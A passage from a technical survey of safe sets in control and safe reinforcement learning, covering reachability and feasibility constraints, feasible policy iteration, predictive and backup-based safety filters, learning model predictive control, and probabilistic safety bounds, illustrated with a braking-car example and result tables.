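No term can be negative, so the sum is zero exactly when the policy never violates a constraint. Separating the first term from the rest gives the recursion C(x) = c(x) + γC(x′), which has the same form as the recursion for the ordinary value function in reinforcement learning.

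The *constraint decay function* depends only on the number of steps N until the first violation:

D(x) = γ^N.

It equals 1 if x already violates a constraint and falls towards 0 as the violation recedes. If the policy never violates a constraint, N is infinite and D is 0. When x is not itself a violation, N is one more than at the next state, so D(x) = γD(x′). Combining the two cases gives

D(x) = c(x) + (1 − c(x))γD(x′).

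With γ = 0.9, a violation 11 steps away gives D = 0.31, and one 44 steps away gives 0.01. It is difficult to learn a function accurately enough to distinguish such small values from zero. But D always lies between 0 and 1, so designers can restrict the network's output to that range. The cost value function has no such convenient range, because each further violation adds to the sum.

### Why a cost budget does not define a safe set

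Most work on constrained reinforcement learning limits the expected value of C over the starting states to a budget η, which is usually above zero. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that this averages danger over the whole trajectory. A car has to keep its distance from other traffic at every moment, and it can stay within a limit on the average and still collide.

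The budget also limits an average over starting states. Suppose a policy crashes once from each of 5 starting states and never from the other 95, and all 100 are equally likely. Its expected cost is at most 0.05, so it meets a budget of 0.1, but meeting the budget doesn't identify the 5 dangerous states.

Applying the budget to each state separately does not solve the problem. With γ = 0.9, a state 22 steps before a single violation has C = 0.9²² ≈ 0.098, which is within a limit of 0.1. One step later, C is about 0.109, which exceeds it. In general, C(x′) = C(x)/γ until the violation occurs, so the cost grows at every step. If the limit η is below 1, any trajectory that starts in the set and leads to a violation must leave the set by the time the violation occurs. If η is 1 or more, the set can contain states that violate the constraint.

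Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* that a zero budget is correct in principle but hard to learn. A network approximating C rarely outputs exactly zero, so a small error can make a safe state look unsafe. A worst margin can be well above zero in safe states, so a small error need not make them look unsafe.

A positive budget still makes sense where occasional violations are tolerable or unavoidable. The 2023 paper *Iterative Reachability Estimation* notes that when the dynamics are random, even the best policy may have some chance of failure from much of the state space. A strict division into feasible and infeasible states then classifies too many states as infeasible.

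### The emergency braking experiment

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on a car that must avoid a stationary obstacle with as little braking as possible. With d for the distance, v for the speed and u for the braking deceleration, the dynamics are

d′ = d − 0.1v and v′ = v − 0.1u, with u between 0 and 10 m/s².

Each step lasts 0.1 s, the real-time constraint is d ≥ 0, and the reward is −u². The paper takes d ≥ v²/20 as the maximal safe set, which requires 5 m at 10 m/s. This formula is for continuous motion. In the discrete simulation, the car travels 5.5 m before stopping, because it keeps its starting speed throughout each step.

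They varied the virtual-time constraint in model predictive control. The controller optimised over ten steps, and they started a run from each state to find where it remained feasible.

| Virtual-time constraint | Region compared with the maximal safe set |
|---|---|
| d ≥ 0 for 2 steps | Too weak: initially feasible region too large, endlessly feasible region too small |
| d ≥ 0 for 10 steps | Both regions almost equal to it |
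| Barrier d − 0.5v² | Too strong: both regions much smaller |
| Barrier d − 0.05v² | Both regions equal to it |
| Safety index d² − 5v − 0.12 | Endlessly feasible region smaller than the initially feasible one |
| Safety index √d − 0.23v − 0.12 | Equal to it |
| Reachability value d − v²/20 | Both regions equal to it |

As the theory predicts, the two-step constraint accepted states from which a collision was already certain, and from some safe states the controller braked too late. The barrier with k = 0.5, where k is the coefficient of v², was too conservative. It requires a distance of 50 m at 10 m/s, ten times the true stopping distance, so the controller braked immediately when it could have waited.

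The safety index d² − 5v − 0.12 is not valid under the brake limit. At a distance of 7.1 m and a speed of 10 m/s, the index is just above zero, but one step of full braking lowers it to about −7.9, even though the car can stop in time.

"Equal" in the table means approximately equal. For the barrier h = d − 0.05v², Yang and colleagues allowed h to fall by at most a tenth of its value per step, and they chose that rate without checking that the brakes could satisfy it. While the car is moving at 1 m/s or more, full braking lowers h by 0.05 m per step, so no action satisfies the limit once h is below 0.5 m.

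Two constraints with nearly the same region can still produce different driving. With the barrier, the car slowed before it neared the boundary. With the reachability value, it could wait until the boundary to slow down, because that constraint only requires the next state to be inside the region and does not limit how fast the value falls.

A policy trained by reinforcement learning for only 50 steps under the reachability constraint satisfied the constraint at first but violated it one step later, while the car was still clear of the obstacle, and the car eventually crashed. After 10,000 training steps, the policy kept the car inside the feasible region throughout. Both runs used the same constraint, so the policy caused the crash.

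Under all four types of constraint, the regions were small after 10 iterations and close to the maximal safe set after 10,000. Early in training, the reachability and safety-index constraints gave policies an initially feasible region much larger than the endlessly feasible one. Under the barrier constraint, the two were nearly the same from early on, because the limit on how fast h may fall also rules out many states that would fail a few steps later. Yang and colleagues plot these regions but do not measure their areas.

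In a second task, a unicycle steered around a circular obstacle, with four state variables and no formula for the reachability value. The feasible region from a learned reachability value was much larger than the one from a hand-made barrier, and close to the one from a long pointwise constraint. With the barrier, some trajectories began in states labelled infeasible and still avoided the obstacle, so a violation in virtual time does not prove that there will be one in real time.

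### Feasible policy iteration

Policy iteration, a basic algorithm of reinforcement learning, alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2023) adds a step that identifies the region in which the current policy is safe. Inside this region, the improved policy picks the action with the best long-term reward among those that keep the next state inside. Outside it, the improved policy ignores reward and picks the action that most reduces the danger.

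The policy at the start of this section brakes at only 5 m/s² and is safe where d ≥ v²/10. A car 8 m from the wall at 10 m/s is outside that region. With danger measured by the worst future margin, the new policy brakes at 10 m/s² there. About 0.23 seconds later, the car is 6 m from the wall at 7.7 m/s and has entered the old region, where it can stay. The starting state therefore belongs to the new policy's region. That region also contains every state in the old one, because the new policy never leaves the old region from inside.

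This idea underlies the proof that the region never shrinks from one round to the next. Yang and colleagues also prove that the region converges to the maximal safe set, and that the remaining error in the feasibility function is multiplied by at most γ each round. The reward converges to the best achievable within the region at the round where one starts counting. All of these results assume finitely many states and actions, deterministic dynamics and exact evaluation.

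The neural version learns the constraint decay function and counts a state as feasible when the value is below 0.1, since a network rarely outputs exactly zero. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.99, any state whose first violation is at least 230 steps away counts as feasible. The approximation is sound if a system that can avoid violations for that long can avoid them forever, which is plausible for a braking car but not for every system.

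The next table gives the share of runs with a violation on four simulated control tasks, averaged over three training runs. All runs began in feasible states. The Lagrangian methods add a penalty for violations to the objective and increase the penalty's weight while violations continue. Constrained policy optimisation instead imposes an approximate cost constraint at every update.

| Method | Cruise control | Lane keeping | Pendulum | Quadrotor |
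|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained policy optimisation | 4.2% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Lagrangian, based on SAC | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Lagrangian, based on PPO | 2.8% | 8.7% | 2.9% | 100% |
| SAC with hand-made barrier | 4.2% | 0% | 8.7% | 31.1% |
| Feasible policy iteration | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Predictive control without constraints | 20.8% | 43.5% | 17.4% | 100% |

Feasible policy iteration was the only method with no violations on any task. However, the test was small, probably with between 15 and 24 starting states per task, judging from the percentages. The method did not always earn the highest reward among the safe methods. On a scale where 0 matches a constrained predictive controller and −1 matches a random policy, it scored −0.10 on the pendulum, while constrained policy optimisation scored −0.04.

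On four robot navigation tasks with many more state variables, feasible policy iteration had close to zero violations but did not eliminate them. In small grid worlds, where tables replaced the networks, it quickly reached zero violations and the best return, while the Lagrangian method oscillated. A Lagrangian method must raise its penalty until it outweighs the reward of a dangerous action, whereas feasible policy iteration rules out that action as soon as the feasibility function identifies it.

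### Reachability-constrained reinforcement learning

Yu and colleagues use the worst future safety margin under the policy being trained as the constraint. If the starting state is in the maximal safe set, the policy should maximise reward while keeping this margin non-negative. Otherwise a violation is certain, so the policy should only maximise the margin. Earlier reachability methods learned the safest policy for every state and ignored reward, so a car following such a policy would brake even when far from a wall.

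The maximal safe set is not known in advance, so Yu and colleagues use a penalty network like the one that Ma and colleagues trained alongside their safety index. The penalty weight settles at a finite value in states where some policy can satisfy the constraint, and rises to a cap in states where none can. By the time the weight reaches the cap, safety dominates the objective. The algorithm therefore applies the right objective both inside and outside the safe set.

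If the starting states cover the maximal safe set, any policy that solves the constrained problem is safe when started from any state in that set. Yu and colleagues prove convergence to a locally optimal policy, again for finitely many states and under conditions that practical networks do not fully meet. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) adopts their definitions of a policy's feasible set and the largest feasible set, and *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) also defines the feasible set separately for each policy.

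The first test of the reachability method used a point with a position, a velocity and limited acceleration, for which a grid solver computed the correct feasible set. The learned set matched it closely, while predictive control with a barrier gave a smaller one. A simulated quadrotor then had to follow a circle that extended beyond its height limits. Over five training runs, the reachability method learned to follow the circle accurately within the limits and to stop violating them. A barrier-based method also avoided violations, but the quadrotor only moved horizontally because the barrier classified any vertical motion as unsafe. On Safety Gym robots with 76 to 112 sensor readings, the reachability method had the fewest violations.

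These results describe the policy after training. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method explores the boundary of the feasible set and therefore causes more violations early in training, which would matter on a real machine. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also objects that minimising the worst violation does not ensure that a system outside the feasible set returns to it, even when some control could bring it back. It adds that the worst margin is a weak training signal. If a policy has one large violation and several small ones, removing the small ones does not change the value of any state before the large one.

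### Learning the region from recorded data

*Offline* reinforcement learning trains on a fixed set of recorded transitions, such as logs of earlier driving, so the algorithm never acts during training and cannot cause harm through early violations. Zheng and colleagues' method, FISOR, uses such data to learn the feasible region before it trains a policy. This avoids a feedback loop in which errors in the policy distort the region, which then causes further errors in the policy.

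FISOR starts from the discounted reachability recursion, which takes the best action at the next state. This is risky with recorded data, because the network may assign a very good value to an action that nobody tried. FISOR therefore considers only recorded actions and uses an asymmetric loss. In the sign convention used here, the loss weighs an error nine times as heavily when the state's value is below a recorded action's value as when it is above. This brings the state's value close to that of the best recorded actions. If no driver in the data braked harder than 5 m/s², the learned region would be close to d ≥ v²/10, even if the car could brake harder.

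The policy then imitates the recorded actions selectively. Inside the feasible region, it ignores actions predicted to leave the region and gives more weight to those with high reward. Outside the region, it favours actions that improve the worst margin. The policy is a diffusion model, a network that produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. At each time step, FISOR samples 16 candidate actions from the policy and carries out the one with the best predicted safety.

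Zheng and colleagues compared FISOR with six other methods on 26 simulated tasks, using three training runs per task and 20 test episodes for each. FISOR was the only method to stay within the cost limit on every task, and it earned the highest return among the safe methods on most of them. The limits were 10 per episode on the harder tasks and 5 on the rest, so a method could stay within them and still violate the constraints. FISOR's average cost rounded to zero on only seven tasks. On one car-pushing task it was 0.89 of the limit, or about 9 per episode. On a swimming task FISOR was the only method within the limit, but it performed the task poorly, with a normalised return of −0.04.

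Two further tests support the design. When Zheng and colleagues identified the feasible region with a cost value function instead of the worst margin, the return fell on all eight tasks and the cost rose above the limit on two. On one car task, the return dropped from 0.73 to −0.33 because approximation errors made much of the feasible region look infeasible. When they removed the training objective for states outside the region, the cost exceeded the limit on five of six tasks because the policy had not learned how to recover.

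## Safe sets defined by a backup plan

The methods so far describe the safe set in advance, with a formula, a grid or a trained network. A filter can instead test each state just before the machine enters it. The state counts as safe if the filter can find a plan that leads from it to a state where the machine can safely remain, without breaking a constraint on the way. For a car, that final state can be any standstill in front of the wall.

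Hobbs and colleagues argue that defining a safe set by a backup plan is often easier than finding a large invariant set in advance, because simulating one emergency manoeuvre for a few seconds is usually manageable. If the surroundings change, the engineer only has to update the simulation.

The plan must end in a set called the *terminal set*. This set must be control invariant for a finite plan to prove safety forever, but it can be very small. For example, a drone can end its plan by hovering. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, but it can fly in a circle, and a spacecraft can drift along an orbit that keeps clear of other craft.

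The controller that proposes the plans doesn't have to be reliable, because the filter checks each plan before relying on it. If a new plan fails the check, the machine can carry out the last plan that passed. Hobbs and colleagues point out that even a neural network can therefore serve as the backup. If the network proposes poor plans, the filter intervenes more often, but the machine stays safe.

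### The predictive safety filter

A *predictive safety filter* finds its plan by optimisation. At each step it receives a proposed control u_prop and solves

minimise ‖u₀ − u_prop‖ over all plans u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1},

subject to three conditions. Every control must respect the control limits, the predicted states x₀ to x_{N−1} must lie in the constraint set, and the final state x_N must lie in the terminal set. The filter applies u₀, discards the rest of the plan and solves the problem again from the next state. If some valid plan begins with the proposed control, the filter leaves that control unchanged. The machine may never actually enter the terminal set, as long as it always could.

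A filter of this kind would be useless if it could suddenly find itself without a valid plan. Wabersich and colleagues rule this out with a standard argument from predictive control. Suppose the filter has found a plan u₀, …, u_{N−1} that ends at x_N. It applies u₀, and the machine moves to x₁, as predicted. From there, the controls u₁, …, u_{N−1} still lead to x_N. Since the terminal set is control invariant, some control ū keeps the machine inside it for one more step. The shifted plan

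u₁, u₂, …, u_{N−1}, ū

therefore has N steps and meets every condition. The optimiser may find a better plan, but this one always exists. So if the problem has a solution at the first step, it has one at every later step, a property called *recursive feasibility*. In the terms of the previous section, every initially feasible state is also endlessly feasible.

The states with a valid plan therefore form a control invariant set, although nobody has written that set down explicitly. A longer horizon makes this set larger. For the braking car, the cautious set d ≥ v²/5 can serve as the terminal set. It requires 20 m at 10 m/s. With a one-second horizon, the car can brake to 5 m/s over 7.5 m and then needs only 5 m more to be in the terminal set, so 12.5 m is enough. A two-second horizon reduces the required distance to 10 m, the true limit.

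Wabersich and colleagues found the same effect on their pendulum, using time steps of 0.05 seconds. With a horizon of 2 steps, the predictive filter was one of the two filters that altered the proposed controls most. With 20 steps, its safe set was slightly larger than the one from the reachability grid. They had shrunk the grid's safe set a little to allow for numerical error.

The filter guarantees only that the machine stays within its constraints. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) adds a condition for tasks that also require convergence, such as keeping a car in its lane. The plan's cost must stay below a bound that falls from step to step, so the cost acts much like a Lyapunov function.

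### Dead ends

Without a terminal set, the shifted plan has no safe last step, and the proof fails. As in the reachability example, a filter with a one-second horizon accepts the car at 8 m and 10 m/s, although the car can no longer stop in time, and within a fifth of a second no valid plan remains.

Requiring the plan to end at a standstill removes the dead end, but with a one-second horizon it also rules out every speed above 5 m/s. A car doing 10 m/s would have no valid plan even 500 m from the wall. The engineer then needs a longer horizon or a larger terminal set. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) notes that computing a plan over a longer horizon might take too long, even if the engineer knew the required horizon. It also notes that numerical methods can produce larger terminal sets, but the guarantee is lost if the result is not exactly control invariant.

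Making the terminal set smaller as a precaution doesn't necessarily help, because a subset of the maximal safe set may not be control invariant. For example, the one-second gap d ≥ v, discussed under barrier functions, is a subset of the maximal safe set at speeds up to 10 m/s, but it isn't control invariant. If a plan ends at d = 8 m and v = 8 m/s, the filter may find no valid plan at the next step, although the car could still stop.

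### Braking at the last moment

The simplest filters simulate one fixed backup policy from the next state instead of optimising. If the backup fails from there, they apply it now. Suppose the backup is full braking at 5 m/s², the terminal set is any state where the car is stopped and doesn't overlap the wall, and the filter checks every 0.2 seconds. The car is 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s, and the driver is coasting.

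Coasting for 0.2 seconds would leave the car 10 m from the wall, exactly the distance it needs to stop under full braking, so the filter allows coasting. At the next check, another 0.2 seconds of coasting would leave 8 m, which is too short for the backup plan to stop the car. The filter rejects coasting and brakes at 5 m/s² until the car stops at the wall. A barrier filter with α(h) = h would have begun to brake gently 20 m from the wall.

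Hobbs and colleagues note that such abrupt switching can wear out actuators and feel unpleasant to passengers. But users of some machines want a late intervention. One example is the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, whose backup is always the same roll and pull-up. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground and began to recover when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off.

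### Backup CBFs, model predictive shielding and gatekeeper

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three filters that all start from a backup policy and a terminal set that the policy keeps the machine inside. The filters differ in which trajectory they check and what they do when the check fails.

To evaluate a *backup CBF*, the filter simulates the backup policy from the current state. The value h is the smaller of the worst safety margin along the trajectory and the margin by which the trajectory ends inside the terminal set. This is close to the V^π of So and colleagues, except that the filter computes it by simulation during operation, so a network doesn't have to learn it. The filter then imposes barrier conditions at several points along the simulated trajectory and solves a quadratic program for the nearest control that meets them. It intervenes gradually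 and never applies the backup policy itself.

*Model predictive shielding* simulates the proposed controller for one update interval and the backup after that. If the combined trajectory stays in the constraint set and ends in the terminal set, the proposed controller runs for the interval; otherwise, the backup runs. The filter for the coasting car worked this way.

*Gatekeeper* simulates the same kind of trajectory but tries many switching times, up to a chosen limit, and keeps the latest one that passes. The proposed controller can then run until that time without another search. The backup takes over only when no positive switching time passes.

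The difference matters when the backup works if started now, fails if started a moment later and works again if started later still. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s and a crossing 5 m wide begins 10.5 m ahead. A lorry will reach the crossing in four seconds. If the car brakes fully now, it stops just short of the crossing. If it drives on for 0.2 seconds before braking, it stops 1.5 m inside, in the lorry's path, so model predictive shielding brakes now. But if the car drives on for 0.6 seconds before braking, it stops half a metre beyond the crossing before the lorry arrives. Gatekeeper finds this plan, or a longer one, and lets the car continue. The car then passes through states from which braking immediately would not save it, so its safety depends on the lorry's movement being predicted correctly.

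Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts the proposed control in every state where model predictive shielding does, provided the search includes the single update interval. Gatekeeper also accepts it throughout the interior of the region where the backup CBF leaves the control unchanged, but not necessarily on the region's edge.

They also ran two simulated driving tasks, with five trials each. In the hallway task, an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through it at twice the robot's top speed, and the backup was to hide in a side pocket. In the highway task, the car's lane was clear, and the backup was to move to an empty lane further over.

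| Filter | Hallway: proposed control kept | Hallway: goal reached | Hallway: time per step | Highway: proposed control kept | Highway: time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | 28.8% | No | 10.3 ms | 60.8% | 27.9 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 1.3 ms | 67.5% | 2.6 ms |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 10.9 ms | 100% | 3.6 ms |
| Gatekeeper, parallel search | 87.5% | Yes | 1.3 ms | 100% | 3.0 ms |

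In the hallway, the backup CBF and model predictive shielding sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, so it never reached the goal. With gatekeeper, the robot hid in the pocket once and then continued. On the highway, the other two filters made the car change lanes although it could have driven straight. Both tasks suit gatekeeper because the proposed controller stays safe for long stretches in which the backup looks worse. One of the review's authors also helped develop gatekeeper. With a short search limit or a coarse choice of switching times, gatekeeper behaves almost like model predictive shielding.

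### Terminal sets from past runs

When a machine repeats the same task, its controller can build the terminal set from past runs. In *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks. A Data-Driven Control Framework*, Rosolia and Borrelli (2016) define the *sampled safe set* as every state the machine visited in runs that reached the target without breaking a constraint. This set is control invariant because each state in it has a recorded control that leads to the next recorded state, and the machine can rest at the target. The shifted-plan proof therefore applies, provided the dynamics are deterministic and the controller knows them.

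The method needs one successful run to start with, which can be very slow, such as a racing car's lap at low speed. In later runs, the controller plans a few steps ahead and must end its plan at a recorded state. It includes the recorded cost of finishing from that state in the plan's total cost, which ensures that no run has a higher cost than the one before. Each successful run adds new states to the set.

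In one simulation, a car had to drive around an obstacle to a target as quickly as possible while estimating an unknown limit on its acceleration. The controller planned only four steps ahead. The objective, which combined the number of steps with the estimation error, fell from 65 in the first run to 16.6 after seven more. The final run took 16 steps, the same number as the optimal solution.

A set of separate points is awkward to optimise over because the optimiser has to choose which point to aim for at every step. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks* (Rosolia and Borrelli, 2017) replaces the points with their *convex hull*, which contains all their weighted averages. For linear dynamics, this makes the problem convex and, on a small example, cuts the computation by several orders of magnitude.

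The hull also contains states that the machine never visited, so its invariance needs a separate argument. Suppose a state x is a weighted average of recorded states xᵢ with weights λᵢ. Apply the average of the recorded controls, with the same weights. If the dynamics are linear, x′ = Ax + Bu, the next state is

x′ = Σ λᵢ(Axᵢ + Buᵢ) = Σ λᵢxᵢ′,

an average of recorded states and hence also in the hull. For example, one recorded run may contain the car at 10 m and 10 m/s under full braking, and another the car parked at the wall. Halfway between them is a car at 5 m and 5 m/s. Half braking, at 2.5 m/s², stops it in exactly 5 m.

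The argument also requires the constraint set and the control limits to be convex, so that averages of permitted states and controls are permitted too. If a robot passed a pillar on the left in one run and on the right in another, an average of the two routes can pass through the pillar. The argument can also fail when the constraints are convex but the dynamics are nonlinear. A system whose next state is x² − 2 stays at −1 or 2 if it starts there, but from 0 it moves to −2, outside the hull. Rosolia and Borrelli state that the guarantees generally do not hold for nonlinear systems, although they have used the hull successfully in autonomous racing.

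Two later methods rely on similar assumptions. *Sample-Based Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems* (2019) extends the hull to linear systems with disturbances. *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2019) enlarges the terminal set with the filter's earlier plans, even if the machine never carried them out. The proof requires the planning problem to be convex.

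### The price of planning online

A barrier filter solves a small quadratic program at each step. A predictive filter generally has to solve a nonlinear optimisation problem over the whole plan before the next control is due. Wabersich and colleagues report that this raised the computation on the pendulum by several orders of magnitude. Shortening the planning horizon saves time but shrinks the safe set.

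A filter with a fixed backup takes less computation, but its safe set includes only states from which that backup keeps the system safe. A backup that brakes at only 2.5 m/s² gives the cautious set d ≥ v²/5 again. Engineers can give the filter several backups and have it intervene only when just one still works. Hobbs and colleagues describe a related system that prevents collisions between aircraft by choosing from nine manoeuvres.

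All these filters also depend on the model's accuracy. On the wet road described earlier, the filter in the coasting example would brake too late. Longer plans make predictions more sensitive to errors. Simulations also check only a finite number of moments, so a trajectory can break a constraint between two of them unless the engineer adds a margin.

A disturbance can push the machine into a state from which the optimiser finds no plan. The usual remedy is to let the plan violate the state and terminal constraints at a high penalty, so that the filter always returns a control input. Wabersich and colleagues warn that the machine may then never return to the safe set.

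## Safe sets under noise and unknown dynamics

Every safe set so far depends on a model of the machine, which engineers build from a limited number of measurements. Suppose an engineer brakes a car hard 20 times and records decelerations between 4.6 and 5.2 m/s². The set d ≥ v²/10 assumes 5 m/s², which some of the stops did not reach. Assuming 4.6 m/s² would be more careful, but the next stop could be weaker still, and no number of tests rules out 4 m/s². The engineer can assume a deceleration so low that nobody would doubt the brakes can reach it, which makes the set very small, or can accept some chance of being wrong. An engineer who accepts that chance should report it with the set, because a boundary based on 20 stops may coincide with one based on 20,000, and users could not otherwise tell them apart.

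### Robustness, probability and confidence

A state is *robustly safe* if some policy keeps the system in the constraint set for every disturbance within known bounds. The wet-road set d ≥ v²/8 is a set of such states, and it does not depend on how often the road is wet.

*Probabilistic safety* treats the disturbance as random. A state is safe over a horizon of H steps if the system stays in the constraint set throughout with probability at least 1 − ε. For example, an engineer might tolerate the road being icy on one stop in 1,000.

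*Confidence* refers to uncertainty about the model. For example, the brakes may have a fixed maximum deceleration that the engineer does not know. If test stops show with 95% confidence that it is at least 4.5 m/s², then the set d ≥ v²/9 is safe with at least 95% confidence.

An ε of 5% and a confidence of 95% have different consequences for a fleet of cars. If each stop independently has a small chance of ice, accidents are scattered across the fleet, and more test data will not prevent them. If the brakes' performance was estimated wrongly, every car that relies on the boundary is in danger at every stop, but more data makes this error less likely.

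Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, assume that the dynamics and the range of the disturbances are known, but have only samples from the disturbance distribution. With confidence at least 1 − δ over those samples, the system stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − ε from each state in any set the method accepts. With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, at most one data set in 20 would lead the method to accept a set containing a state with more than a 1% chance of failure.

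Robust safety also depends on whether the bound limits the disturbance at each moment or in total. Most work bounds it at each moment, so the analysis must allow for the worst value all the time. *LEAP-CBF* (So, Yu and Fan, 2026) bounds the total instead. Its certificate is the smallest total disturbance that would cause a failure under a fixed fallback policy. For the car under full braking, with pushes measured by the speed they add, this is √(10d) − v. At 12.1 m and 10 m/s it equals 1 m/s, so the car stops in time under any pushes that add less than 1 m/s in total, even a single sudden one. A bound of 1 m/s² at every moment would exclude this state, because the car would then need 12.5 m to stop. The paper proves that filters built from the exact certificate keep the system safe while the total disturbance stays within the budget. However, it learns the certificate with reinforcement learning,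 and the proof does not extend to the learned version.

### When no state is safe forever

Small risks at each step accumulate. If a machine has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing at each step, independently of what happened before, its chance of surviving 10,000 steps is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. At ten steps per second, 10,000 steps take less than 17 minutes. After 100,000 steps, the chance of survival is about 1 in 22,000.

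When noise is unbounded, better control cannot always bring the risk per step to zero. Suppose a robot must stay within 1 m of a mark on a line, and each step adds a random displacement from a normal distribution, which is unbounded, with a standard deviation of 0.25 m. Even if the controller could return the robot exactly to the mark before every displacement, about 1 displacement in 16,000 would exceed 1 m. The chance of leaving is at least this high at every step, so the chance of staying within 1 m forever is zero from every starting point.

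Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, show that if the constraint set contains a region the system never leaves, the probability of staying safe forever is the probability of reaching that region without a violation on the way. If there is no such region, the probability is zero. This is the case for any bounded constraint set when unbounded noise, such as Gaussian noise, is added to the state.

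Wu and colleagues assume continuous dynamics, a closed and bounded constraint set, and independent disturbances that stay within a closed, bounded range and can fall near any point of it. They prove that some state is then safe forever with positive probability if and only if the constraint set contains a non-empty robust invariant set, which no disturbance in the range can make the system leave. Without such a set, from every state some finite run of disturbances would take the system out of the constraint set. Each such run has a positive probability, and over infinite time one of them eventually occurs.

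In the cubic system from the section on Lyapunov functions, states with |x| up to about 0.88 are robustly safe under disturbances between −0.2 and 0.2. If the disturbances are random and the system moves in small steps, a trajectory starting at 0.9 usually drifts into that range and then stays safe forever, but a run of outward disturbances can drive it to an unsafe state first. Wu and colleagues' method similarly has two stages. It first computes a robust invariant set, which requires the range of the disturbances but not their distribution, and then uses samples to bound the probability of reaching that set in time.

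The same difficulty led to an error in the theory of barrier functions. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) adapts the CBF inequality to continuous random noise by requiring the expected rate of change of h to be at least −h. It then states that a system satisfying this condition stays in the safe set with probability one. A particle that only diffuses along a line is a counterexample. If h is its position, the expected rate of change is zero, so the inequality holds wherever h ≥ 0, yet the particle eventually moves below zero. Clark and Fan (2023), in *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold*, identify the flaw in the proof and show that a different kind of barrier, which grows without limit towards the boundary, gives safety with probability one. But *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control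 Barrier Functions* (2021) points out that the control may then have to be unbounded at the boundary, which no real motor can provide. For these reasons, work on noisy systems usually gives a probability of staying safe over a finite horizon.

### Bounding and estimating the chance of failure

Let p_H(x) be the smallest achievable chance of failing within H steps from x. It equals 1 at a failure state. Elsewhere p₀(x) = 0 and

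p_H(x) = min over u of the expected value of p_{H−1}(x′).

Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that this recursion gives the exact probability. Solving it would require a separate minimisation at each of infinitely many states, so engineers bound or estimate the probability instead.

A *stochastic barrier function* B bounds the chance of failure under a fixed policy. It is never negative and is at least 1 at every failure state. If the expected value of B never rises from one step to the next inside the constraint set, B is a *supermartingale* there, and the chance of ever failing from x is at most B(x). The same reasoning applies to a gambler who starts with 5 cents, plays games that are fair or worse, and can't go into debt. The gambler's chance of ever holding a dollar is at most 5%, since a higher chance would make the expected wealth exceed 5 cents.

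If noise prevents B from being a supermartingale, its expected value may be allowed to rise by up to β per step, and the chance of failing within H steps is then at most B(x) + βH. Laurenti and Lahijanian give the example of a point that starts within 0.25 of zero, must stay between −1 and 1, and moves at each step by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. One valid barrier is B = x², which is at most 0.0625 at the start and rises by 0.01 per step on average, so the chance of failure over ten steps is at most 16.25%. Their own barrier, a fourth-degree polynomial found by an optimiser, gives a bound of 17.25%, while the true chance is below 2%.

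Most of this looseness comes from β, the largest expected rise anywhere in the constraint set. The bound applies β at every step, even if the system rarely visits the state where that rise occurs. After 100 steps, the bound from x² exceeds 1 and is useless. Dividing the state space into cells and bounding the transitions between them can bring the bound as close to the true probability as desired, but the computation grows with the number of cells.

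A *safety critic* is a neural network that estimates the chance of failure from experience. Its input is usually a state and an action. Its training target is 1 after a failure and otherwise its own estimate at the next state. A filter can block actions whose estimated risk exceeds, say, 5%. With a discount factor, the critic learns the expected value of the constraint decay function described earlier, which understates the risk of failures far in the future.

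Even with a perfect critic, the risk over a whole run can exceed the filter's threshold. Suppose each action proposed by the main controller has a 1% chance of causing an immediate crash, and the backup policy is safe afterwards. If the critic measures the risk of taking one proposed action and then switching to the backup, that risk is always 1%, so a filter with a 5% threshold accepts every proposal. The probability of a crash within 100 steps is then 63%. Failures are also scarce in training data, where perhaps only one run in 10,000 fails.

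### Growing a safe set from a seed

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents SafeOpt, which addresses a simpler problem where one experiment does not affect the outcome of the next. For example, an engineer might tune a drone's controller by flying one short test per setting. The result of each test must stay above a safety threshold, but the engineer doesn't know in advance which settings achieve this. The safe set here contains settings instead of states.

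The algorithm needs one or more settings that are already known to be safe, called the *seed*. It models the unknown result as a Gaussian process, like the one that Berkenkamp and colleagues used for regions of attraction, which gives every setting a lower and an upper confidence bound. It also needs a smoothness constant L, the most that the result can change per unit of change in the setting. A new setting a′ joins the safe set if some setting a already in it satisfies

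lower bound at a − L × (distance from a to a′) ≥ threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0, the Lipschitz constant L is 2, and tests at a setting of 1.0 give a lower bound of 0.6. Every setting within 0.3 of 1.0 is then safe, so the set runs from 0.7 to 1.3. If tests at 1.3 give a lower bound of 0.8, the set extends to 1.7. SafeOpt tests the most uncertain setting among those that might be the best and those that might enlarge the set. Each confidence interval can only shrink, so the safe set never loses a setting.

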